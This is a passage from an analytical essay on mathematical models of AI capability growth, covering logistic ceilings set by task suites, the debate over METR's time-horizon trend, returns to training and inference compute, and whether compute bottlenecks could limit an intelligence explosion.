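A task can remain useful over several passes before the model masters it, as the informative-group formula would suggest. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports an experiment that kept the total amount of training data fixed but used fewer different problems and repeated them more often. With moderate repetition, performance depended mainly on the total amount of data.

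### S-curves within a single run

*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance, reports an even closer fit to an S-curve, but for learning within a run, while the model's weights stay fixed. Five AI models worked on 134 long tasks in science, software, mathematics and other fields, usually for 12 hours and with three runs per task. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task. The models could run their own tests and submit work to a grader as they went. They could improve only by using the files, notes and feedback they had accumulated during the run.

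Over about 38,000 hours, the average of the best scores so far closely followed

P(t) = P_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β),

where t is the time spent on the task, P_max is the fitted ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half of it, and β is the steepness. The average R² was 0.998, so the curve accounts for nearly all the variation in the averages. A fit to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours to within about one point on a scale of 100. Three other S-shaped formulas fitted nearly as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points against 0.39, while a straight line in the logarithm of time had an error of 0.72. The data therefore show a bend, but they don't strongly favor one S-curve over another. Progress on individual tasks was much less regular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps.

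The paper explains the curve by treating each task as a network of small achievements, in which each one makes its neighbors easier to reach. If x is the share of the attainable score that the agent has already earned, a simplified version of this process gives

dx/d(ln t) = β·x(1 − x).

The two factors, what the system can already do and what it still has to learn, are the same as in the growth model. But time enters as a logarithm, because the paper assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount the agent has to search through. In ordinary time, the equation becomes dx/dt = β·x(1 − x)/t. Dividing by t slows progress even when most of the task remains, so the early part of the curve is a power of time rather than an exponential.

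One experiment supports the factor x. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in a continuous 12-hour run and 36.1 when it had six separate two-hour runs and only the best result counted. Earlier progress thus helped the model make further progress, beyond the benefit of having more chances to succeed.

*EdgeBench* is only indirect evidence about training, because an agent that keeps its notes can learn from a series of failures that would give GRPO no signal. It also tracks the best score so far, which cannot fall, whereas training can make a model worse. *EdgeBench* cautions that P_max may describe only what was attainable over the period measured. Neither *EdgeBench* nor the experiments of Khatri and colleagues tested the recursive part of the growth model, because the learning method stayed the same throughout each run.

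### More tasks or more kinds of task

Changing the number of tasks while keeping compute fixed tests more directly whether tasks limit progress. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, using models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. They separately varied the number of environments, tasks, and attempts at each environment-task combination. When they varied environments or tasks, they always used 256,000 combinations, eight attempts at each, and 1,000 model updates.

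They defined the loss L as −ln(success rate) on held-out tests and fitted L = K·D^(−α) + L_min, where D is the quantity they varied and L_min is the loss that remains however large D becomes. A larger α means that increasing D helps more. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and coding. The last column is calculated from α.

| What increases | α | Fall in avoidable loss per doubling |
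|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% |
| Attempts | 0.11 | 7% |

The ranking was the same in all 21 tested combinations of model, algorithm and subject. Extra attempts ranked last even though they used more compute, and with equal compute their exponent fell to 0.07 or 0.08. When there were few environments, adding tasks barely helped. Adding variety also had little effect at 256 environments and 10,240 tasks, where doubling either number changed the success rate by less than two percentage points.

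The benefit of more environments came mostly from new "worlds", such as a different code repository, app or website. New tools or rules within an existing world helped about as much as new tasks did. In a software repair test, He and colleagues replaced 64 variants of one repository with eight variants of each of eight repositories. The success rate on unfamiliar repositories rose from 18.0% to 26.1% with the same compute. A million tasks from a handful of repositories may therefore improve a model much less than their number suggests.

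Other experiments also favor variety. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 coding exercises of four kinds did better on mathematics tests than one trained on 20,000 of a single kind. Xu and colleagues found that scores rose gradually as they increased the number of environments from 8 to 2,739 on the same training budget. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978, with smaller gains after the first 500. *EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, but on weak evidence. Going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85, which could happen even if each environment helped equally, because the first step added 25 and the second only 10.

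Zhu and colleagues trained models on up to 200 image-based environments with a fixed compute budget and found that adding environments did not reliably help, as performance went up and down as the number grew. Averaged over familiar and unfamiliar environments and two model sizes, training on all 200 improved scores by 43.4% relative to the untrained models. Training on 30 environments sampled from across the categories did about as well, at 44.6%. Training on 30 that the researchers selected to cover many skills with little overlap or conflict improved scores by 95.6%.

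Part of the explanation may be that adding environments under a fixed budget leaves less training for each, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some may not have had enough. They also found that an update that helps the model in one environment can make it worse in another. A single model trained on a mixture of image-based environments scored 10.7% lower than separate models trained on one environment each. With text versions of the same environments, the gap was only 1.3%. The growth model doesn't account for such conflicts, because it has no way for a new task to make the model worse.

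The number of environments is also a poor measure of how many different tasks a developer can make from them. In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026), ordinary training on 50 environments raised a small model's average score from 49.2 to 50.2, and training on 300 raised it only to 50.4. Training on larger tasks made by combining environments produced scores of 50.8 with the original 50 environments and 51.9 with all 300.

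## How does growth end when the task suite is fixed?

If nobody adds tasks and compute stays constant, the simplified model reduces to the logistic equation, dg/dt = r·g·(1 − g/S), and capability levels off at the suite ceiling S. How fast it gets there and how much warning comes first depend on assumptions about how strongly capability speeds up improvement and how many tasks are very hard.

### Solving the equation

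To solve the equation, first move everything that contains g to one side:

dg / [g(1 − g/S)] = r dt.

The fraction on the left equals 1/g + 1/(S − g), and each part integrates to a logarithm:

ln g − ln(S − g) = rt + constant.

Taking exponentials, with g₀ as the starting capability, gives

g/(S − g) = [g₀/(S − g₀)] · e^(rt).

If task difficulties are evenly spread, the left side is the number of solved tasks divided by the number of unsolved ones. This ratio grows exponentially at the rate r forever, even while capability levels off. Solving for g gives

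g = S / (1 + [(S − g₀)/g₀] · e^(−rt)).

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose g starts at 1, S = 100 and r = 1 per year. The system begins with one solved task for every 99 unsolved ones. After ln 99 years, or about 4.6, half the tasks are solved, and capability is 50 and growing at its fastest, 25 per year. After another 4.6 years, there are 99 solved tasks for every unsolved one, and capability is 99. From then on, the gap to the ceiling halves about every 0.7 years but never closes.

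A harder suite raises the final capability much more than it delays the halfway mark. Doubling S to 200 doubles the final capability, but the system reaches the new halfway mark of 100 only 0.7 years later than it would have reached 50 with the old suite. Even if S is 1,000, the system reaches the halfway mark after 6.9 years. Doubling r halves all these times and leaves the final capability unchanged.

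### Estimating the ceiling from early growth

The next table uses the same starting point and improvement rate with different ceilings.

| Year | S = 100 | S = 200 | S = 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.70 | 2.71 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 16.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 | 20.1 |
| 5 | 60 | 85 | 129 | 148 |
| 10 | 99.6 | 198 | 957 | 22,026 |

After two years, a tenfold difference in the ceiling changes capability by only about 6%. A small error in the growth rate would hide this difference. For example, an exponential curve with r = 0.97 and no ceiling stays within 1.4% of the S = 100 curve for the whole two years.

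Sharp, Browning and colleagues (2021), in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry*, distinguish structural from practical identifiability. A model is structurally identifiable if unlimited, perfect data would fix its parameters, while practical identifiability depends on the quality and quantity of the data people actually have. The logistic ceiling is structurally identifiable, since three perfect measurements are enough to calculate it, but it usually isn't practically identifiable from a few noisy measurements from the early years.

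Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* why S-curves so often produce bad forecasts. Early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate and very little about the ceiling, and after the midpoint this reverses. The problem is worse if the process isn't exactly logistic. In one of their examples, growth is purely exponential until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, so even infinitely many perfect measurements before that point could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. The band version of U has almost the same property.

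These errors also tend to make the estimated ceiling too low. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, warns that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. Sandberg and colleagues found that fits tend to place the midpoint close to the present, which puts the ceiling at about twice the current level. When they fitted curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated midpoint kept moving forward with the date of the forecast until the real midpoint arrived. They suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, at least when the slowdown builds up steadily, as in the logistic equation.

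Outside knowledge of the process can help in estimating the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues tested how much by repeatedly sampling five noisy points from the first half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. Over 500 trials, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. The test may overstate the accuracy of both methods, because the researchers assumed in advance that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centered on the true value.

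A developer training on a fixed suite can estimate the ceiling, S, more directly by measuring the share of tasks the model still fails, U. If difficulties are evenly spread, S = g/(1 − U), where g is the model's present capability, so a model that fails 90% of the tasks has a ceiling ten times its present capability. This method doesn't require fitting a curve, but it requires access to the suite and some confidence about how difficulty is distributed. Outsiders usually have only a series of published results.

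### The argument over METR's trend

METR publishes the best-known series of this kind. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is expected to complete half the time. METR has found that the horizon grows exponentially.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models and found that the midpoint had already passed, on June 6, 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison favored the S-curve because it has an extra parameter and was fitted to minimize that error, while METR had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts of continued exponential growth were fragile. They still considered such growth plausible and accepted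 that the data alone could not rule out either shape.

METR rejects logistic fits to its data for much the same reason as Sandberg and colleagues. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, growth has shown no sign of slowing, and fitting only the left side of the curve means small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes".

The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) that the S-curve forecast failed with the next model released after the analysis. He compares it with official forecasts of solar power, which predicted year after year that growth was about to level off. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR still described progress as rapid in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The curve's estimated midpoint had fallen less than six months before the newest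 model in the data, about where the bias toward the present would put it.

The LessWrong analysis *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to METR's results, including one with a ceiling. All four fit about equally well, so the results don't establish that growth is exponential. The curves gave very different forecasts for when models would reach a time horizon of one month. The average date was September 2028 with exponential growth and November 2027 with one kind of accelerating growth, while the curve with a ceiling almost never reached one month.

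The recent growth rate is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to finish the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Tests also have ceilings. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and METR (2026) acknowledged that even its enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. If scores on such a suite flatten, it may be because the models have stopped improving or because the suite has run out of hard tasks.

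Developers were adding training tasks and compute throughout the period METR's trend covers, so the trend does not test the fixed-suite model. It does show that a ceiling is hard to find from growth data, even with unusually careful measurements.

When nobody understands the process behind a trend, Alexander suggests expecting the trend to last about as long again as it already has. If the AI trend began in 2019, that means roughly another seven years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two. He recommends this rule only as a fallback to understanding the process. It would be a poor guide for a developer with a fixed suite, because it would predict a long continuation for an old trend even if most of the tasks were already solved.

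### Explosive growth that still ends at S

Suppose that feedback is as strong as in hyperbolic growth, but the suite is still fixed:

dg/dt = r·g^p·(1 − g/S), with p above 1.

The last factor still stops growth at S. For p = 2, the same method of integration gives the time at which the system reaches any capability g:

t = (1/r) · [1/g₀ − 1/g + (1/S) · ln(g(S − g₀) / (g₀(S − g)))].

With the earlier numbers, capability takes 0.92 years to rise from 1 to 10 and eight weeks to rise from 10 to 99. The logistic system takes 6.8 years to rise from 10 to 99. Without a ceiling, capability would become infinite after exactly one year, by which time the system with the ceiling has reached only about 28. Growth is fastest at two thirds of the ceiling, at almost 1,500 per year. In general, growth peaks at p/(p + 1) of the ceiling, so with stronger feedback the slowdown starts closer to the ceiling.

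With a larger suite of S = 200, the system reaches 100 after 1.02 years, slightly before it would have reached 50 with the smaller suite. Unsolved tasks are less scarce at every level, so the system improves faster early on, which speeds up its later improvement.

As with the amplifier, stronger feedback speeds up growth without moving the end point, which matters for forecasts based on recent acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from a METR investigation that AI had already at least doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. She wrote that if this acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. In the growth model, compounding acceleration is compatible with any ceiling S well above the current level. Whether it leads to superintelligence depends on S, and the acceleration gives little information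 about where S is.

The data don't determine p well either. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But several accelerating curves fitted each measure well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The LessWrong analysis of METR's data also fitted a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, but the estimated date barely moved from the one its author had assumed before looking at the data.

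If p really is well above 1, people would have very little time to respond to a shortage of tasks. In the example, the system goes from having most of the suite unsolved to nearly finishing it in eight weeks. Genewein and colleagues consider a related problem one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement. They expect that the process might stall or degenerate if feedback and evaluation can't be scaled up equally fast.

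### When a few tasks are extremely hard

The logistic ending also depends on the assumption that task difficulties are evenly spread up to S. Whatever the distribution, we can define U as the share of tasks harder than g, so that growth follows

dg/dt = r·g·U(g).

The hardest part of the suite then determines how growth ends. If many tasks have nearly the same high difficulty, U stays large until the system reaches them and then drops suddenly. If the suite has a few tasks at each of many higher difficulty levels, U falls slowly over a very wide range.

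A Pareto distribution describes the second case. It has a long tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but not negligible, and economists have used it for the lengths of tasks in a model of AI research. Suppose the easiest tasks have difficulty 1 and the share harder than g is

U = g^(−α),

where a smaller α means a longer tail. If α is 0.5, each doubling of capability cuts the unsolved share by 29%. At a capability of 100 the system still has 10% of the suite to learn from, and at 10,000 it has 1%. Putting this U into the growth equation gives dg/dt = r·g^(1 − α), whose solution is

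g = (g₀^α + α·r·t)^(1/α).

If capability starts at 1, with r = 1 and α = 0.5, it equals (1 + t/2)² after t years. It reaches 4 after two years, 36 after ten and 121 after twenty. The percentage growth rate falls continuously, from 100% a year at the start to 10% a year when capability is 100. But the yearly gain in points keeps rising, and capability eventually passes any level. If α is above 1, the yearly gains shrink, but capability still has no ceiling.

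The table compares the three cases, all starting at 1 with r = 1. The first two have S = 100.

| | Even difficulty, p = 1 | Even difficulty, p = 2 | Pareto tail, α = 0.5, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years to reach 10 | 2.4 | 0.92 | 4.3 |
| Years to reach 50 | 4.6 | 1.03 | 12.1 |
| Years to reach 99 | 9.2 | 1.08 | 17.9 |
| Unsolved share at 99 | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Yearly gain is largest | at 50 | at 67 | never peaks |
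| Ending | levels off at 100 | levels off at 100 | slows without stopping |

In the Pareto case, capability reaches 4 after two years, by which time its proportional growth rate has halved. A forecaster who assumed a logistic curve would infer a ceiling of 7, but the system passes 7 in its fourth year. An early slowdown is therefore weak evidence for a nearby ceiling.

A real suite is finite, so the tail must end. In a suite of 10,000 tasks with α = 0.5, the system would have one unsolved task left at a capability of about 100 million, which it would reach after 20,000 years at this rate. The formula would break down long before then, because it counts tasks far beyond the system's ability as fully useful.

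If the system can learn only from tasks near its own level, growth depends on whether "near" means within a fixed ratio of its capability or within a fixed distance. With a fixed ratio, such as tasks up to three times as hard, the useful share of tasks still falls as g^(−0.5). With a fixed distance, the share falls as g^(−1.5), because tasks get further apart as they get harder. Capability then grows roughly as t^(2/3), with smaller gains every year. A long tail of hard tasks delays the end of growth only if the system can still learn from the next task despite the gap in difficulty.

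### When success on each task rises gradually

So far the system has either solved a task or not. Suppose instead that the success rate on each task follows an S-curve in the logarithm of training compute:

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + (Cᵢ/C)^b),

where Cᵢ is the compute at which the model passes task i half the time and b is the steepness. The average score on the suite is the average of all these curves, and its shape depends mostly on how the midpoints Cᵢ are distributed.

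If every task has the same midpoint, the suite average follows the same S-curve as a single task. The average rises more slowly if the midpoints are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over a 10,000-fold range of compute. If each task goes from a 10% to a 90% success rate as compute rises tenfold, the average score is about 4% at the bottom of that range, 25% after the first tenfold increase, and 50%, 75% and 96% after the next three. Raising the average from 10% to 90% takes about 1,900 times as much compute, compared with ten times as much for a single task.

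The middle of this average curve is almost straight, with each tenfold increase in compute adding 25 points. Once the last hard tasks are nearly solved, the score flattens within about one more tenfold increase. A forecaster who saw only the straight part could not tell from its shape how far it continued. If the scores are percentages, the line has to end at 100, but that is the suite's ceiling and not necessarily the model's. If the midpoints instead cluster around the center of the range, the average is one wide S-curve, which bends earlier and gives more warning.

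METR's results suggest that differences between tasks matter a lot. Its GPT-5 agent had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes only six attempts per task, and an agent with a 90% success rate would pass all six about half the time, so some of the tasks it always passed are probably not fully solved. Still, tasks of similar length clearly vary a lot in difficulty, and only those with mixed results would give a training signal under GRPO.

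The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a suite's tasks were spread evenly across lengths on a logarithmic scale, models would solve many of the 2-to-30-minute tasks at about the same time. U would drop sharply there and then fall more slowly, and someone fitting a logistic curve could mistake the slowdown for the approach to the ceiling.

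## What must be assumed about returns to compute?

In the earlier example, with a ceiling of 100 and constant compute, the system took 9.2 years to raise its capability from 1 to 99. Ten times as much compute might cut this to less than a year or barely change it, depending on the returns to compute. People use "returns to compute" for three different relationships, which modelers need to distinguish.

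### Capability, learning speed and research output

More inference compute can make an existing system more capable, for example by letting it think for longer. More training compute can get a developer through the same training sooner. More experiment compute can help researchers, whether people or AIs, to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues list a shortage of each as a separate possible bottleneck. We can separate them in the simplified model by giving each its own function:

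g = A · f(C_inf),

dA/dt = k · v(C_train) · w(C_exp) · g · U.

Here f is the effect of inference compute on capability, v is the effect of training compute on the speed of learning, and w is the effect of experiment compute on research. The 2024 forum model contains only f, which is equivalent to setting v and w to 1. While all three kinds of compute stay fixed, the improvement rate is r = k·f·v·w, so more of any kind can speed up improvement. As before, the suite ceiling S does not depend on any of them, so faster learning shortens the time to reach the ceiling without raising it.

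Inference compute differs from the other two because it also raises capability directly. Suppose S is 12 and log C is 6, as in the earlier table of early and late systems. The algorithm stops improving as its quality, A, approaches 2. If the developer keeps buying compute after that, every tenfold increase still adds 2 to capability. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models a pause in AI development, assumes that compute doubles every six months. At that pace, capability would rise from 12 to 13.2 in a year and to 14.4 in two. Capability grows only linearly here as compute grows exponentially, but capability has no ceiling.

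In the forum model, using more compute during training can also produce a worse algorithm. If log C is 7 during training instead of 6, the system runs out of unsolved tasks when A is only 1.71, because the extra compute has solved tasks that would otherwise have required a better algorithm. If both systems later get enough compute to raise log C to 8, the one trained with less compute reaches 16 and the other reaches 13.7. A developer could avoid this by limiting the compute the model may use on each attempt, so that some attempts still fail.

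### Ten times the compute

Capability takes (2 ln 99)/r years to grow from 1 to 99, or 9.2 years when r is 1. The table shows how ten times more compute changes this time under different assumptions about r. The starting capability is 1 in every case, to isolate the effect on speed.

| Returns to compute | r is multiplied by | Years from 1 to 99 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9.2 |
| Logarithmic, from a million times the reference amount | 1.17 | 7.9 |
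| Square root | 3.16 | 2.9 |
| Linear | 10 | 0.9 |

In the forum model, the extra compute would also raise the starting capability to 1.17, which shortens the 7.9 years only to 7.7.

Illustrative models often use the square root of research compute. Gan raises it to the power 1/2, an assumed value rather than an estimate, so quadrupling compute doubles the pace of progress at a given capability. In the economic models that Ord examines, research compute enters as C^λ, where λ is at most 1 (linear returns) because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

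With a power law, ten times more compute multiplies r by 10^λ, no matter how much compute the developer already had or in what units we count it. A logarithm lacks this property. "Log C" has a definite value only after we divide C by some reference amount, C_ref, and the forum comment doesn't give one. The choice matters a great deal:

| Present compute, C/C_ref | Ten times more multiplies r by | Years from 1 to 99 |
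|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.33 | 6.9 |
| 1 million | 1.17 | 7.9 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.04 | 8.8 |

A developer might own 200,000 chips and train a model with 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If the speed of improvement is proportional to the base-10 logarithm of compute, the effect of a tenfold increase in compute depends on the unit. If we count chips, the logarithm is 5.3 and the increase speeds up improvement by 19%. If we count operations, the logarithm is 25 and the speedup is 4%. If we count data centers and the developer has one, the logarithm is zero, so the speed of improvement before the increase is zero.

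The commenter came close to this problem in another LessWrong exchange, asking Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, "What log base do you assume?" The base doesn't matter, because changing it multiplies every logarithm by the same constant, which k can absorb. But C_ref is a substantive assumption about the amount of compute at which a system has zero capability, however good its algorithm is. It is hard to say what that amount would be, let alone measure it.

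Experimenters avoid the problem by adding the logarithm instead of multiplying by it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models to solve chess puzzles and described their success rate R as

R = R_ref + B · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref),

where C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R_ref is the success rate at C_ref, and B is the gain from each tenfold increase. If we pick another C_ref, R_ref shifts to compensate and the predictions stay the same.

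We could repair the forum model by writing g = A + B·log(C/C_ref), but compute would no longer multiply the effect of a better algorithm. At any constant level of compute, dg/dt would equal k·g·U, so the improvement rate would still be k. Ten times as much compute would give the system a one-time gain of B and move it further along the same S-curve. The claim that compute speeds up self-improvement therefore depends on the multiplication in g = A·log C, for which the commenter gave no argument.

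### Where the logarithm came from

The commenter did argue for the logarithm itself, on the grounds that repeated attempts bring diminishing gains. A task that the model solves with probability p on one attempt takes around 1/p attempts to solve. As with the robot's flaws, the number of tasks solved therefore grows as the logarithm of compute only if the suite has as many tasks with p between 1% and 10% as between 0.1% and 1%, and so on for each lower tenfold range.

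In Cheng and colleagues' tests on the planning task BoxNet, for example, their Qwen model before training solved 3.8% of the problems on a single attempt and 34% within 1,024 attempts, an average gain of about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in attempts. A problem counts as solved if any attempt is right, so a user would also need a way to recognize the right one.

Hobson replied that someone using a "pretty crude" approach had got "a little more performance for a lot more compute". The returns to one inefficient method are only a lower bound on what compute can do. Later in 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which could use much longer chains of thought. The change in algorithm had made inference compute more useful, which a fixed function f cannot represent. But the gains from longer thinking were also roughly linear in the logarithm of compute. This supports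 the commenter's choice of curve within the range tested, though the argument from repeated sampling didn't establish it.

In the 2023 exchange with Demski, the LessWrong reader had made a much broader claim, that it is "a general law for all intelligence" that gains grow with the logarithm of effort, and cited a 2020 study of language-model training. But that line of research found power laws. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines accuracy as the reciprocal of a model's prediction error and points out that accuracy then rises as the 1/20th power of compute, so doubling accuracy takes about a million times as much compute.

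A power law this weak is hard to tell from a logarithm over a modest range. Ten times more compute raises accuracy by 12%, while the forum model's capability rises by 17% if compute starts at a million times C_ref. The curves separate only over enormous ranges, such as a trillionfold increase, which would multiply accuracy by four and the forum model's capability by three.

Demski asked why the supposed law hadn't slowed programs that play Go. Their returns to compute presumably diminished too, yet Yudkowsky recalled that one of them spent only about 30 minutes of its training at human level. If returns are logarithmic, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to capability. To infer that AI will stay near human level for long, we would also need to know how wide the human range is on the same scale.

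### The scale of capability

A 2026 LessWrong post offers an estimate of that width. Its author observes that a model's chance of passing a given test follows an S-curve that is symmetrical when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms), but not against compute itself. On some IQ tests, a person's chance of answering a question correctly also rises along an S-curve as IQ increases. Going from a 10% to a 90% chance of success takes about 50 IQ points on a typical question and about ten times more effective compute on a typical AI benchmark. The author concludes that a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth roughly 50 IQ points, with a plausible range from 25 to 100, and that exponential growth in compute therefore produces only linear growth in intelligence.

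One reader objected that people design benchmarks to have this shape. Developers release tests that models haven't yet mastered and make them hard enough to last a while, so the curves would look much the same however fast AI was improving. The author answered that the logarithmic scale describes the data most simply. That is a reason to use it as a unit of measurement, but it isn't evidence of how much faster a more capable system does research.

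Returns to compute are linear by definition on the "intrinsic performance" scale described in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which rates a system by the smallest amount of training compute needed to match it. A system that takes ten times as much compute to match is rated ten times as good, even if its test score is only a few points higher.

The growth model can't treat these scales as interchangeable, because it assumes that the speed of improvement is proportional to capability. Let g be capability on the logarithmic scale and E = 10^g the same capability in units of compute. If improvement is proportional to g and unsolved tasks are plentiful, then dg/dt = r·g, and in terms of E this becomes

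dE/dt = r · E · ln E.

E now grows as the exponential of an exponential. Ord uses an equation of this form as an example of growth that overtakes every exponential without becoming infinite in finite time. If improvement is instead proportional to E, so that dE/dt = r·E, then g grows linearly. Both assumptions can be described in the same words, but g grows exponentially under one and linearly under the other. Choosing between them requires evidence about how research speed depends on capability, which test scores alone don't provide.

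### Returns to reinforcement learning

The best-known estimate of returns to training on tasks comes from *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025), which compares the two panels of a chart from OpenAI's announcement of o1. Both panels plot scores on AIME, the mathematics competition, against the logarithm of compute. A hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. At that slope, a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more training compute.

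A later chart is consistent with this estimate, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training from o1 to o3. Ord also found that o3, with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, gained about as much as o1 would have gained from using three times as many tokens. The lines are fairly straight, but Ord presumes they are the middle of a larger S-curve.

Even with such weak returns, reinforcement learning was good value while it made up a tiny part of the cost of training. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Once the two stages cost the same, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025, according to its own chart. Ord estimated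 that matching the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning, and concluded that cheap scaling was nearly over.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the data are too limited for such a conclusion, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes and the slopes are based on a few points. The slope also depends on the algorithm. In a study at much smaller scales, an improved training method had more than twice the slope of GRPO.

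Epoch AI also thought that much of the recent improvement in training efficiency had probably come from better and more diverse tasks. If so, measured returns to training compute partly reflect the quality of the task suite. In the growth model, v depends only on compute, and U depends only on tasks and capability. A real training curve combines the two, so a shallow slope could mean either that compute has low returns or that the model has little left to learn from the suite.

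Shen and colleagues held the tasks constant and varied the model in a chess experiment. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning, giving a score of 1 only if every move was right. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the success rate by a roughly constant amount. This gain was larger for models that had seen more games, and grew about linearly with the logarithm of the amount of pretraining. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern.

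This partly supports the factor g in the equation for dA/dt, since models that started out more capable also learned faster. But pretraining supplied that capability, so the experiment didn't test whether a system's own gains speed up its later learning. Most of the runs were also too short to reveal a ceiling, so Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line instead of the S-curve that Khatri and colleagues used for much longer runs.

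All these slopes relate a model's score to total training compute, not to how fast the model learns per year. If a developer runs the same training on ten times as many chips with no loss from working in parallel, the training takes a tenth of the time, even if the score rises only with the logarithm of total compute. Then v is linear and the time from 1 to 99 falls from 9.2 years to 0.9. Ord's figures therefore don't support a logarithm in the improvement rate.

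In practice, the speedup would be smaller. More chips allow more attempts at once but don't make a single long attempt much shorter. Some of Beam's attempts took over an hour. Extra attempts at the same tasks also help less than new tasks do, as He and colleagues found.

### An explosion with fixed compute

In the exchange with Kokotajlo, the commenter argued that recursive improvement needs algorithms, compute, data and robots, and can't go faster than the slowest of them allows. The commenter roughly estimated that the two million H100 chips expected to ship in 2024 could run only about 46,500 human-equivalent AI workers. The commenter also argued that AI progress would grow with the logarithm of available compute once the easy gains were gone.

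Kokotajlo accepted that the slowest component sets the pace but still expected AI research to speed up more than tenfold. He wrote that an explosion "happens inside a lab with a fixed amount of compute", and that the resulting AIs direct the construction of more chip factories only afterward. He thought this second stage might take several years.

The forum equations are consistent with Kokotajlo's answer. If C is constant, so is log C, and capability grows exponentially as the algorithm improves. Weak returns to compute make it hard to speed up this growth by buying chips, but in these equations only the task suite stops it. But this conclusion depends on leaving out experiments. If researchers need experiments to find better algorithms, a fixed supply of experiment compute could hold them back no matter how many AI researchers the lab can run.

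Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether labor can replace experiment compute. They combine the two into a quantity of research effort,

F = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where K is experiment compute, L is the labor of human and AI researchers, and γ is the weight on compute. The important parameter is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The next table shows what happens if labor grows a thousandfold while compute stays fixed, for an illustrative case in which both start at 1 and γ is 0.5.

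| σ | Research effort rises to |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 (no change) |

Whether AI research could accelerate without more chips depends largely on σ. When σ is above 1, labor can substitute for experiments, perhaps because better researchers choose and design them more carefully. When it is below 1, compute sets an upper limit on research effort.

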